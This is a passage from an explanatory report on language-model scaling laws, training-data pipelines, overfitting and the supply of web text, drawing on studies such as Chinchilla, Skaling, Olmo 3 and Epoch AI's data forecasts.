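All of this work reanalyses the same few hundred training runs, so it can show that the arithmetic is sound but not that 20 tokens per parameter is right for other data or much larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by DeepSeek in which better training data lowered the best ratio.

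### Size and data interact

The Chinchilla law adds one term for model size to another for data, so it assumes that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on a billion tokens or a trillion. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested this assumption at Meta and found that it fails. In their results, increasing size and data together usually lowered the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone.

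Their correction adds one constant, k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This formula is the Chinchilla law when k is 1, but for any other value of k, the effect of extra parameters depends on the amount of data. Videau and colleagues found values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. An earlier formula from Kaplan and colleagues also combined size and data in this way, but it tied the exponents together.

They used 404 runs that another team had published and 134 of their own. They fitted both laws to part of each collection and predicted the rest. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss:

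| Runs to be predicted | Published runs: Chinchilla law | Published runs: Skaling law | Meta's runs: Chinchilla law | Meta's runs: Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the fit | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more tokens | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

An error of 2% may seem harmless, but the whole calculated difference between Gopher and Chinchilla is 1.3%.

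The Chinchilla law is least accurate for large models trained on little text and small models trained on a lot. Its errors there reach several percent, with the predicted loss too high at some corners of the grid of model and data sizes and too low at others. These errors are easy to miss because the law fits well in the middle of the grid.

The last row of the table is based on only seven published runs and three of Meta's, and the new law is barely better on the published ones. On the original Chinchilla runs and on a collection of models trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two laws were about equally accurate.

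The new law also makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters less certain. As compute grows, this ratio falls on the published runs but rises on Meta's own runs. One order of magnitude beyond the published data, the Chinchilla and Skaling laws already give ratios that differ by about a factor of ten.

The floor is uncertain too. On the published runs, E is 0.45 under the Chinchilla law and 0.03 under the Skaling law. Videau and colleagues do not take the lower value to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of their runs came close enough to the floor to show where it is. A lower floor with a slower approach fits about as well as a higher floor with a faster approach. The Chinchilla law's E is therefore a doubtful measure of how predictable text is, and the figure of 2.7% for ten times the compute is also doubtful.

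### Why developers train past the optimum

Many later models, including Llama 3.1 405B, were trained on more text per parameter than under the Chinchilla rule. The rule is based only on training compute, and a smaller model also takes less compute to use.

Hoffmann and colleagues counted among Chinchilla's main advantages that it needed less compute to run. Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models, but they remarked that hardware limits usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was efficient.

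The corrected Chinchilla law gives an idea of the trade-off. These three models would all have Chinchilla's loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token in use (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | about 100 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

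Halving the model to 35 billion parameters increases training compute by 30% and halves the compute needed to use it. The saving makes up for the extra training once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users. Halving the model again takes four times as much training compute as the 35-billion-parameter model, and the saving makes up for that increase only after about 66 trillion tokens. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough to reach the same loss.

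The first halving of model size raises loss only slightly because, for a fixed amount of training compute, the curve of loss against size is nearly flat around its minimum. With the same training compute as Chinchilla, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens would have a loss only 0.3% higher. The flatness also helps to explain why researchers have had trouble agreeing on the exact optimum.

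The last row of the table is the least reliable because it describes a small model trained on a huge amount of text, where the Chinchilla law tends to fail. The calculation also assumes that none of the 29 trillion tokens are repeated. Repeated text needs different laws, which are discussed with the question of whether there is enough text.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

None of these formulas explains why loss should follow a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers one possible explanation, in which a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills. The model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

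Suppose that predicting text requires the *n*th most common skill with a frequency proportional to *n*^(−(1+α)). This is a version of Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words are very common and most are rare. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still makes errors wherever it needs a rarer one, and the frequencies of those rarer skills add up to roughly *n*^(−α). If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to model size N, and the extra loss from unlearned skills falls as N^(−α). Loss keeps falling as the model grows, but more slowly, because each new skill is needed less often than the last.

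Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on toy datasets. They also automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies followed roughly the right power law.

The account is less accurate for data. If a model needs to see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α), where α is the exponent for model size. The corrected Chinchilla law has α = 0.35, which gives 0.26 for data, but the measured value is 0.37. The original, faulty fit was closer, with 0.25 calculated and 0.28 measured. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the account usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

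On the other hand, this account offers a natural reason for model size and data to interact. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that both limit the number of skills a model can learn. Extra parameters help little with skills that never appear in the training text. But the account assumes that the frequency of skills in the text follows a power law, without explaining why.

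### The geometry of the data

Another explanation starts from the idea that data varies in far fewer ways than its raw size suggests. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but most combinations of pixel values are not faces. Images of faces lie near a surface, called a manifold, whose dimension, *d*, is far smaller than the number of pixels.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat training as fitting a function on the *d*-dimensional surface where the data lies. Roughly, a network with N parameters can divide the surface into about N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/*d*). If the network fits the function with a straight line across each patch, its error grows with the square of the width. The loss scales with the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/*d*). When the data has more dimensions, it takes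 more patches to reduce their width by the same factor, so the exponent 4/*d* is smaller.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relationship using artificial data whose dimension they could control, and tested it on image classifiers and small language models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the argument to the amount of data, since more examples also cover the surface more finely.

It is hard to say what the dimension of text would be. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, and the corrected Chinchilla exponent implies about 11 or 12. The two exponents differ largely because only the Chinchilla law subtracts a floor. Text also consists of separate tokens, so it has no obvious smooth surface.

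### How far back a model can look

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent for data from measurements of the text itself, without relying on skills or surfaces. They use two numbers, β and γ. β is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and γ is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is known.

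The argument has three steps:

1. At a distance of *n* tokens, the link has a strength proportional to *n*^(−β). In a dataset of D tokens, random noise has a strength of about D^(−1/2).
2. A model can learn a link only if it stands out from the noise. The greatest distance at which this happens grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. Loss above the floor falls with that distance to the power −γ, so it falls with data as D^(−γ/(2β)).

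For a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Both exponents agreed well with the losses of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on the same text, without any adjustment to make them agree.

Of the three explanations, this one makes the most exact prediction, but it has been tested only over a small range. The training sets were large enough to reveal links only across a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Nobody has tested the theory at the scale of current models, which train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time. The theory also assumes, without explaining why, that links in language weaken with distance as a power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling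 laws from the statistics of words by a different route, but it similarly leaves open why the predictability of language follows a power law.

### Power laws from data without any

The skills account and Cagnetta and colleagues' theory both trace the power law in loss to a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They made a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping from point to point along randomly chosen links, with each point serving as a token. These sequences contain no power law, because all the points are about equally common and the influence of earlier steps fades exponentially.

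They then trained small two-layer language models to predict the next point. The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The squared error of the power-law fit was about 7 times smaller than that of an exponential fit for parameters, and 24 times smaller for data.

They also made the data gradually more like language. The exponent for parameters was 0.98 on sequences generated from the frequencies of word pairs, 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer language model, and about 0.5 on real web text. The exponent for dataset size changed much less. So the structure of the data affects how quickly loss falls with model size, even if it doesn't cause the power law.

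These results show that a power law in loss is weak evidence for any particular explanation. They do not refute the other explanations, since power laws in language may still matter for language models. They also directly weaken the support for the skills account, because Barkeshli and colleagues found that Michaud and colleagues had fitted their language-model exponent without a floor, and that adding one nearly doubles it.

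Barkeshli and colleagues have no complete explanation of their own, but they raise two possibilities. Power laws may develop inside the network during training, or larger models may have more good solutions that are easy to reach, so the same number of training steps lowers their loss further. If the second is right, the power law would partly reflect the training method. Small models often could represent a better solution than the one training finds, and with a perfect training method for every size, the power law in parameters might disappear.

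## What changed in how models are trained?

A developer can use scaling laws to choose how large a model to train and on how much text. In AlexNet's time, people chose one task, collected examples of it and checked the labels. Training on trillions of tokens ended those habits. The developers of a large language model choose a mix of text and train the model to predict the next token, but neither choice specifies how the model should behave. They discover much of its behavior after training it, and then change what they dislike with further training.

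### Text contains its own answers

Paying people one cent per token to label Llama 3.1 405B's training data would have cost $156 billion, roughly 500 times as much as a very large training run in 2025.

With next-token prediction, nobody has to list the tasks a model should learn or build a dataset for each one. A document of 1,000 tokens provides 999 training examples, each with the next token as its answer. These examples require different abilities. Continuing "The capital of Australia is" requires knowing a fact, and continuing "17 + 25 =" requires arithmetic.

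Computer vision relied on labels for longer. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) still argued that human annotations were indispensable. People still label data for language models, but much less of it, and mostly after pretraining. For Llama 3, annotators compared two answers to the same prompt, rated how much better one was on a four-level scale, and could edit the better one.

### From chosen examples to a filtered crawl

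Nobody can pick trillions of tokens by hand either. Most of the text comes from the web, and programs decide which pages to keep. Few companies describe this process in full, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3*, the web pages went through these steps:

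1. **Crawl.** The team took 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies public web pages. They run from 2013 to the end of 2024.
2. **Text extraction.** A program stripped out the page code and kept the text.
3. **Rules.** Simple rules removed very short and very long documents (40% of the crawl), documents with too many symbols or too few letters (22%) and documents that repeated themselves a lot (13%). Other rules removed spam and adult sites and deleted lines such as "items in cart".
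4. **Language.** A small classifier removed documents that it did not recognise as English. This came late because it was slow, and by then it removed only another 2% of the crawl.
5. **Deduplication.** The team removed exact copies, then near-copies, keeping the most recent version of each page. Finally, they cut out long passages that appeared again and again, such as page headers.
6. **Sorting.** Two more classifiers sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality.
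7. **Mixing.** The team decided how much to take from each group, and how often to repeat it.

Only about one document in 80 reached the model:

| Stage | Web documents left | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Rules and language filter | 38.7 billion | 15% |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Near-copies removed | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
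| Repeated passages removed | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Selected for training | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The second-to-last deduplication figure hardly changes in the final pass because that pass mainly shortened documents. It removed 14% of the remaining text.

The rules and the language filter cost about $11,300 in rented computing time.

*FLUX* (2026) finds that the core design of other Common Crawl pipelines is largely the same. Small differences between them can still matter a great deal. A common rule for catching garbled text removes pages in which less than 80% of the characters are letters, but it also removes pages full of mathematical formulas. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan lowered that threshold to 26%, loosened or dropped seven other rules, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this filtering stage. About 87% of documents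 then passed it, compared with 33% under the usual rules. More junk also got through, so they then used a model to remove another third of the documents.

Developers still have to define good text, but they do it with a relatively small number of examples. To train Olmo 3's quality classifier, the team used chatbot conversations and explanations for laypeople as good examples, and ordinary web pages as bad ones. The classifier then scored billions of documents by their resemblance to one group or the other. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 500,000 documents, then trained a small model to imitate its ratings. In both cases, the developers set the standard but never saw most of the resulting decisions. No one reads all the pages that pass the filter either, and some contain harmful or deliberately planted text.

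### Choosing the mix

Olmo 3's pretraining text is 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% computer code. Most of the rest is mathematics. To choose the proportions of topics and sources, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, fitted formulas to predict these results from the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average result.

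The chosen mix of web topics has far more science and software than the web does. When the team tested it on models with a billion parameters, the average result improved, but results on 13 of 54 tasks got worse. Optimising for a different set of tests, such as coding or mathematics, produced a different mix. A developer can therefore use data to steer a model towards broad areas of ability without specifying what it should do in each case.

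Developers also save some of their best data for the end. Olmo 3's developers pretrained it on nearly 6 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 100 billion in a stage they call midtraining. More than half of the midtraining text was synthetic, including mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs and worked examples of reasoning.

This phase uses less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, but well-targeted data can still change a model substantially at this stage. In one trial, the team trained a partly finished model on 10 billion tokens, half of them from a collection of mathematics exercises. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, rose by 38 points. The collection's developers had designed it with GSM8K in mind, so the gain is a poor measure of general mathematical ability.

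### Overfitting and double descent

Much of the skill in training a network like AlexNet, which saw every image about 90 times, lay in preventing overfitting.

In the classical account, error on new examples follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. A very small model misses real patterns in the data. A larger one captures more of them, so its error falls. Past some size, the model also fits chance patterns in the training data, and its error rises again.

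Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a gentle curve. A straight line misses the bend. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through every point exactly, but only one set of coefficients does so, and the resulting curve may swing wildly between the points to fit small errors in the measurements.

Researchers found that as a model grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak comes where the model can only just fit its training set, according to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). A polynomial with 100 coefficients can pass through ten points in infinitely many ways, and common training methods tend to find one of the smoother ones.

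Double descent also means that adding training data can increase a model's test error. This can happen when the model is larger than it needs to be to fit its training set, and the added examples bring it to the point where it can only just fit them all.

The effect is clearest in experiments that encourage memorising. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes image classifiers trained for up to 4,000 epochs on a dataset with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong.

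### From ninety passes to about one

Double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that ordinary training practices, such as stopping training early, may suppress it. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) offers the simpler explanation that these models are trained on so much text that they have not yet reached the point where overfitting begins.

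A rough calculation supports him. AlexNet's labels supplied about 0.2 bits of information per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B's training text would supply about 39 bits per parameter even if each token supplied only one bit.

Xiao splits the loss on new data into two parts:

loss on new data = training loss + generalisation gap

The gap between training loss and loss on held-out data measures overfitting. When he trained an image classifier on a small dataset, the two losses started out close and then separated. When he trained language models on web text, the losses stayed close, even after he had increased model size 500-fold and compute 250,000-fold. The only way to improve such a model is to lower its training loss, which usually takes more compute.

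He also tested L2 regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting that penalises large parameters. It raised an image classifier's accuracy on new ImageNet pictures from 70.3% to 76.4%, although accuracy on the training pictures fell. In a language model with 151 million parameters, it barely lowered the loss, from 2.980 to 2.975. A related technique called weight decay lowered the loss further, to 2.952, but apparently not by reducing overfitting. Researchers still lack a good explanation of what weight decay does in language models.

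Training in a single pass also makes progress easy to measure. At each step, the program calculates the loss on a batch before using that batch to adjust the parameters. If the text is new to the model, this loss measures how well the model predicts unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore fit their scaling laws to a smoothed training loss instead of measuring held-out loss separately. This no longer works from the second pass onwards, because the model has already trained on the same text.

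"One pass" is slightly misleading because the pretraining mix can itself contain repeats. Olmo 3's larger model trained for slightly less than one epoch, but its mix includes the code collection about three times and one set of mathematics pages about four and a half times. The best web pages can appear up to seven times. Near-copies that deduplication misses have the same effect as repeats. As a result, the training loss slightly underestimates the loss on new text. Even without repeats, it would not estimate the loss on text of a different kind.

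### Planning a run that happens once

With a small dataset, a researcher can train dozens of networks and keep the one that does best on held-out data. A very large model usually costs too much to train twice, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so developers have to work out its settings on smaller models.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta used the fixed-compute method from the Chinchilla study, with budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the trend as:

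best number of tokens ≈ 0.29 × compute^0.53

Meta then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of its largest trial. The extrapolation gave a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to the one Meta built.

Extrapolating that far is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. With the exponent rounded to 0.53, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, but with an exponent of about 0.538, it gives 16.55 trillion. A moderate error in size raises the loss only slightly, though, because the curve of loss against size is nearly flat around its minimum, and Meta found that it gets flatter as compute increases.

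The learning rate needs a different kind of adjustment. Each unit in a wider network adds up more inputs, so if every parameter moves by the same small amount, the total can change by much more. One remedy, from research by Yang and colleagues, is to reduce the learning rate of most layers in proportion to their width and adjust the starting values to match. A rate that works well in a narrow model should then carry over to a wide one. Meta's settings follow nearly the same proportion:

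| Llama 3 model | Width (values per token) | Highest learning rate | Width × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4,096 | 0.0003 | 1.23 |
| 70B | 8,192 | 0.00015 | 1.23 |
| 405B | 16,384 | 0.00008 | 1.31 |

Wider models don't always use lower learning rates. Olmo 3's larger model is wider than the smaller one but used twice the learning rate. Its batches were also twice as large, which partly compensates for the higher rate because averaging over more text makes each step less noisy.

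Some results from small models do not carry over to large ones. Xiao found three cases in which the method that worked better at small scale worked worse at large scale. Meta found that adding training problems from GSM8K at the end of pretraining raised its 8-billion-parameter model's score on that test by 24%, but made almost no difference to its 405-billion-parameter model. A team that can afford only one large run may not find out that it made the wrong choice, because it has no other large run to compare with.

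Developers adjust the training data during a run. While training its 405B model, Meta added more mathematics, newer web pages and more non-English text, and reduced the share of data it had found to be low quality.

### Keeping thousands of chips running

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips at once. Over 54 days, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to the settings. The other 419 were unexpected and came about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty chips caused 148 and problems with their memory caused another 72, while software bugs caused 54.

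The figures work out to about one unexpected interruption per chip every six years, so the individual chips were not especially unreliable. But the chips work in step, and one failure can halt all the others until the program restarts from its last saved copy. At the same failure rate, AlexNet's six-day run on two graphics cards would have had less than a 1% chance of an interruption.

Hardware also fails in smaller runs, but less often. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week and four spare machines kept ready to replace broken ones. At larger scales, automation handles most failures. Meta's engineers had to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

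Failures that produce no error message are harder to deal with. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance detected 5,948 of these in three months, alongside 38,236 ordinary ones. ByteDance's system checks for sudden jumps in the loss or in the size of the parameter updates, so the fault may already have damaged the model by the time the system detects it.

### One base model for many tasks

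Getting AlexNet to recognise something outside the contest's categories required collecting new labels, replacing the output layer and training again. A language model's output is text, so the same model can translate, summarise or write code without changes to its design.

Training one general model is also cheaper than training a separate model from scratch for every task. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days went into the base model and nine into post-training. Ettinger and colleagues reused the base to make several models: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and a set trained by reinforcement learning without first training on example answers.

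Instruction tuning, or training on many kinds of written instructions with suitable responses, further reduced the need for separate models. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes instruction tuning's main purpose as teaching a model to follow human directions across many tasks, so that developers don't need to retrain it for each one.

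Developers also specify most directly in post-training how they want a model to behave, but often in response to what they find. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training. In each round, the latest model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a second model picked the best, and the chosen answers became training examples. In the early rounds, the team noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data, so it wrote rules to remove some of these examples and limited the share of others.

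The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. Olmo 3's developers included instructions and worked reasoning in its midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so even the base model has learned from more than web text.

### Was any of this new?

All five changes have precedents. In the 2010s, language researchers routinely used word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from unlabelled text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. Researchers fed the same vectors into separate networks for tasks such as translation or judging whether a review was positive. Vision researchers took networks trained on ImageNet, kept most of the layers and retrained the rest to classify medical scans or satellite images. ImageNet's pictures came from web searches. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three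 decades before the 2019 paper that made it famous, and shows that it also occurs in simple linear models.

Reusable parts and learning without labels both existed before large language models. But people who reused those parts still had to define a task. They chose the possible outputs, collected labelled examples and trained a network to match them. With a large language model, a user can often skip these steps and describe the task in the prompt.

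AlexNet, like GPT-3, learned from data how to do its task, but its developers specified its 1,000 possible answers, which included dog breeds, and could test each of them on labelled pictures. GPT-3's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens. Post-training makes some of these much more likely than others, and developers can state rules and test whether the model follows them. But they cannot list the situations it will meet or check more than a tiny fraction of its possible answers. This difference from AlexNet is one of degree, but it is large enough to change what developers can know about a model before releasing it.

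The disappearance of overfitting looks like the biggest change, since a technique that improved results by six percentage points on ImageNet did almost nothing for a language model. It is also the easiest change to reverse, because it depends on having more new text than the model can memorise, and a developer who runs out of new text has to repeat old text.

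## Is there enough text to keep scaling?

The best-known estimate of the stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, 19 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B's training data. It comes from Epoch AI's paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised June 2024). The team forecast that if trends continued, language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. Developers would then have to repeat text more often, generate new text with models, or find ways for models to learn more from each token.

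### Counting the web's text

The team worked out the stock in four steps:

1. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which makes about 1,750 tokens per page. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the indexed web has about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
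3. Judging by earlier filtering experiments, developers could use between 10% and 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse.
4. A model can train on the same text several times, so they multiplied the result by three to five.

The middle of these ranges gives about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI puts the total at around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Since this figure counts repeats, the amount of distinct, usable text is much smaller, probably nearer 100 trillion tokens.

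As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that people write 3,100 trillion tokens online in total, including private messages and posts on closed platforms. Training on all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they call it a grave violation of users' privacy. Paying people to write is no better. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

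In 2022, the team first forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026, most likely in 2024. They assumed that about half of this text came from books, scientific papers and similar collections, and so estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, and that models could train on the same text more than once. The estimate rose about 30-fold in two years because researchers had learned to use more of the web, which had grown very little.

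### When one training run would need all of it

At 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio under the Chinchilla law, the amount of text a run needs is:

tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Grok 4's compute, would need 58 trillion tokens. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 5× a year, the text needed grows only about 2.2× a year. At that rate, a run would need 129 trillion tokens after one year, 289 trillion after two, and 300 trillion soon after.

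Other assumptions give quite different dates:

| Assumption | Years until one run needs the whole stock |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.0 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 1.0 |
| 480 tokens per active parameter, as for Kimi K2 | 0.1 |
| Compute grows 2.5× a year | 3.6 |
| Half of the compute goes to reinforcement learning | 2.5 |
| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | 0.7 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 3.5 |

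The third row matters most for current models. Mixture-of-experts models use few of their parameters for each token, so the same compute can process far more text. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP with Kimi K2's ratio of training tokens to active parameters would need about 280 trillion tokens.

Compute also grows unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was short of time and concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

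The forecast is hard to check against actual training runs because the companies with the largest runs do not publish token counts. Trinity Large (2026) was trained on 17 trillion tokens, hardly more than the 15.6 trillion used for Llama 3.1 405B (2024), but it also took only about a thirtieth as much compute.

Progress would continue after the text ran out. Epoch AI calculated that with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before improvement levelled off.

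### What a second pass is worth

The 300 trillion figure allows for repeated text based on work by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on repeated text. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters each, one with four passes over 44 billion tokens and the other with one pass over 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

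They summarised the results in a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, so four passes means R = 3. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. They found it to be about 15, which gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Worth, in passes over new text |
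|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

So four passes are nearly as good as four times the text, but the benefit of more passes shrinks quickly after about 16. Reaching the far end of the table also takes much more compute. With 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by using larger models and more passes, but their best result took about 7,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal model.

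The formula also leaves out overfitting, so it implies that more passes over the data can never raise the loss. But in the experiments, loss sometimes started to rise during training, as it did in models trained for 44 epochs.

### Old remedies for overfitting return

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a network to memorise chance details of its training text. Developers usually set it to 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found this far too weak when a model trains on the same text repeatedly.

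In one study, researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. At the usual weight decay, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When the researchers raised weight decay about 30-fold, loss kept falling as the models grew, even at 140 times the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to tokens.

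They then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start, and averaged their predictions. This is called an ensemble. It helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. The table shows how much more text the usual method would need to match these results:

| Method | Best models they trained | Estimated limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.1× | 2.3× |
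| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.8× | 5.2× |

If the fivefold gain carried over to the largest models, it would delay the shortage in the example above by about two years. That is a big assumption, because Kim and colleagues never used more than 1.6 billion distinct tokens in these experiments. By the usual rule, their best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, also took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal model trained on the same text.

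The approach may be more practical for scarce, specialised text. Kim and colleagues further trained copies of a finished Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained in the ordinary way on the full collection of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* confirms the effect of weight decay. Tuning weight decay together with the other settings lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 in a model with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million distinct tokens. An earlier paper, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, did better than autoregressive models when trained on repeated text. But their losses were about the same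 once both kinds of model had strong weight decay.

Hiding tokens still helped ordinary models a little. In a method called masked-input regularisation, the model trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with some of the input tokens hidden, and predicts the next token both times. This can make it rely less on memorised details of the passage. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, but each training step took more compute.

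At 1.4 billion parameters, the method lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. It also raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%, which is only five points above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Laws for scarce text

The Chinchilla law fails in these experiments because the effect of adding text again depends on model size. Increasing the number of distinct tokens from 100 million to 400 million lowered the loss more in larger models than in smaller ones.

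*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* proposes a replacement called SoftQ, based on the idea that models learn skills in order of frequency:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

N is the number of parameters, U is the number of distinct tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. As in the Skaling law, the terms for size and text are raised to a power together. To test the formula, Xu's team fitted it to runs with up to 300 million distinct tokens and predicted the losses of five runs with 400 million. The formula's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. All of these runs were tiny by current standards.

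SoftQ assumes unlimited compute. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, connect that case to the ordinary one, in which compute is limited and new text is plentiful. Their formula keeps the Chinchilla law but changes the amount of text in it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

Here D is the number of new tokens, and D′ is the number of extra tokens made by repeating or rewriting them. η is the value of an extra token, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as new). Without extra tokens, the formula is the Chinchilla law. With unlimited extra tokens, it gives the lowest loss a model of a given size can reach on a fixed collection of text. A developer can compare the two losses to see whether more compute would still help or only new text would.

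In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeating text can add at most about 15 times the original text, whatever the model's size. Qin and colleagues found that this limit shrinks as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants give a limit of about 8 times the original text for a model with 100 million parameters and 4 times for one with 600 million. Extrapolating to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters gives only 0.6 times. The advice to make four passes would then be right for models with around 3 billion parameters, and larger models should make fewer.

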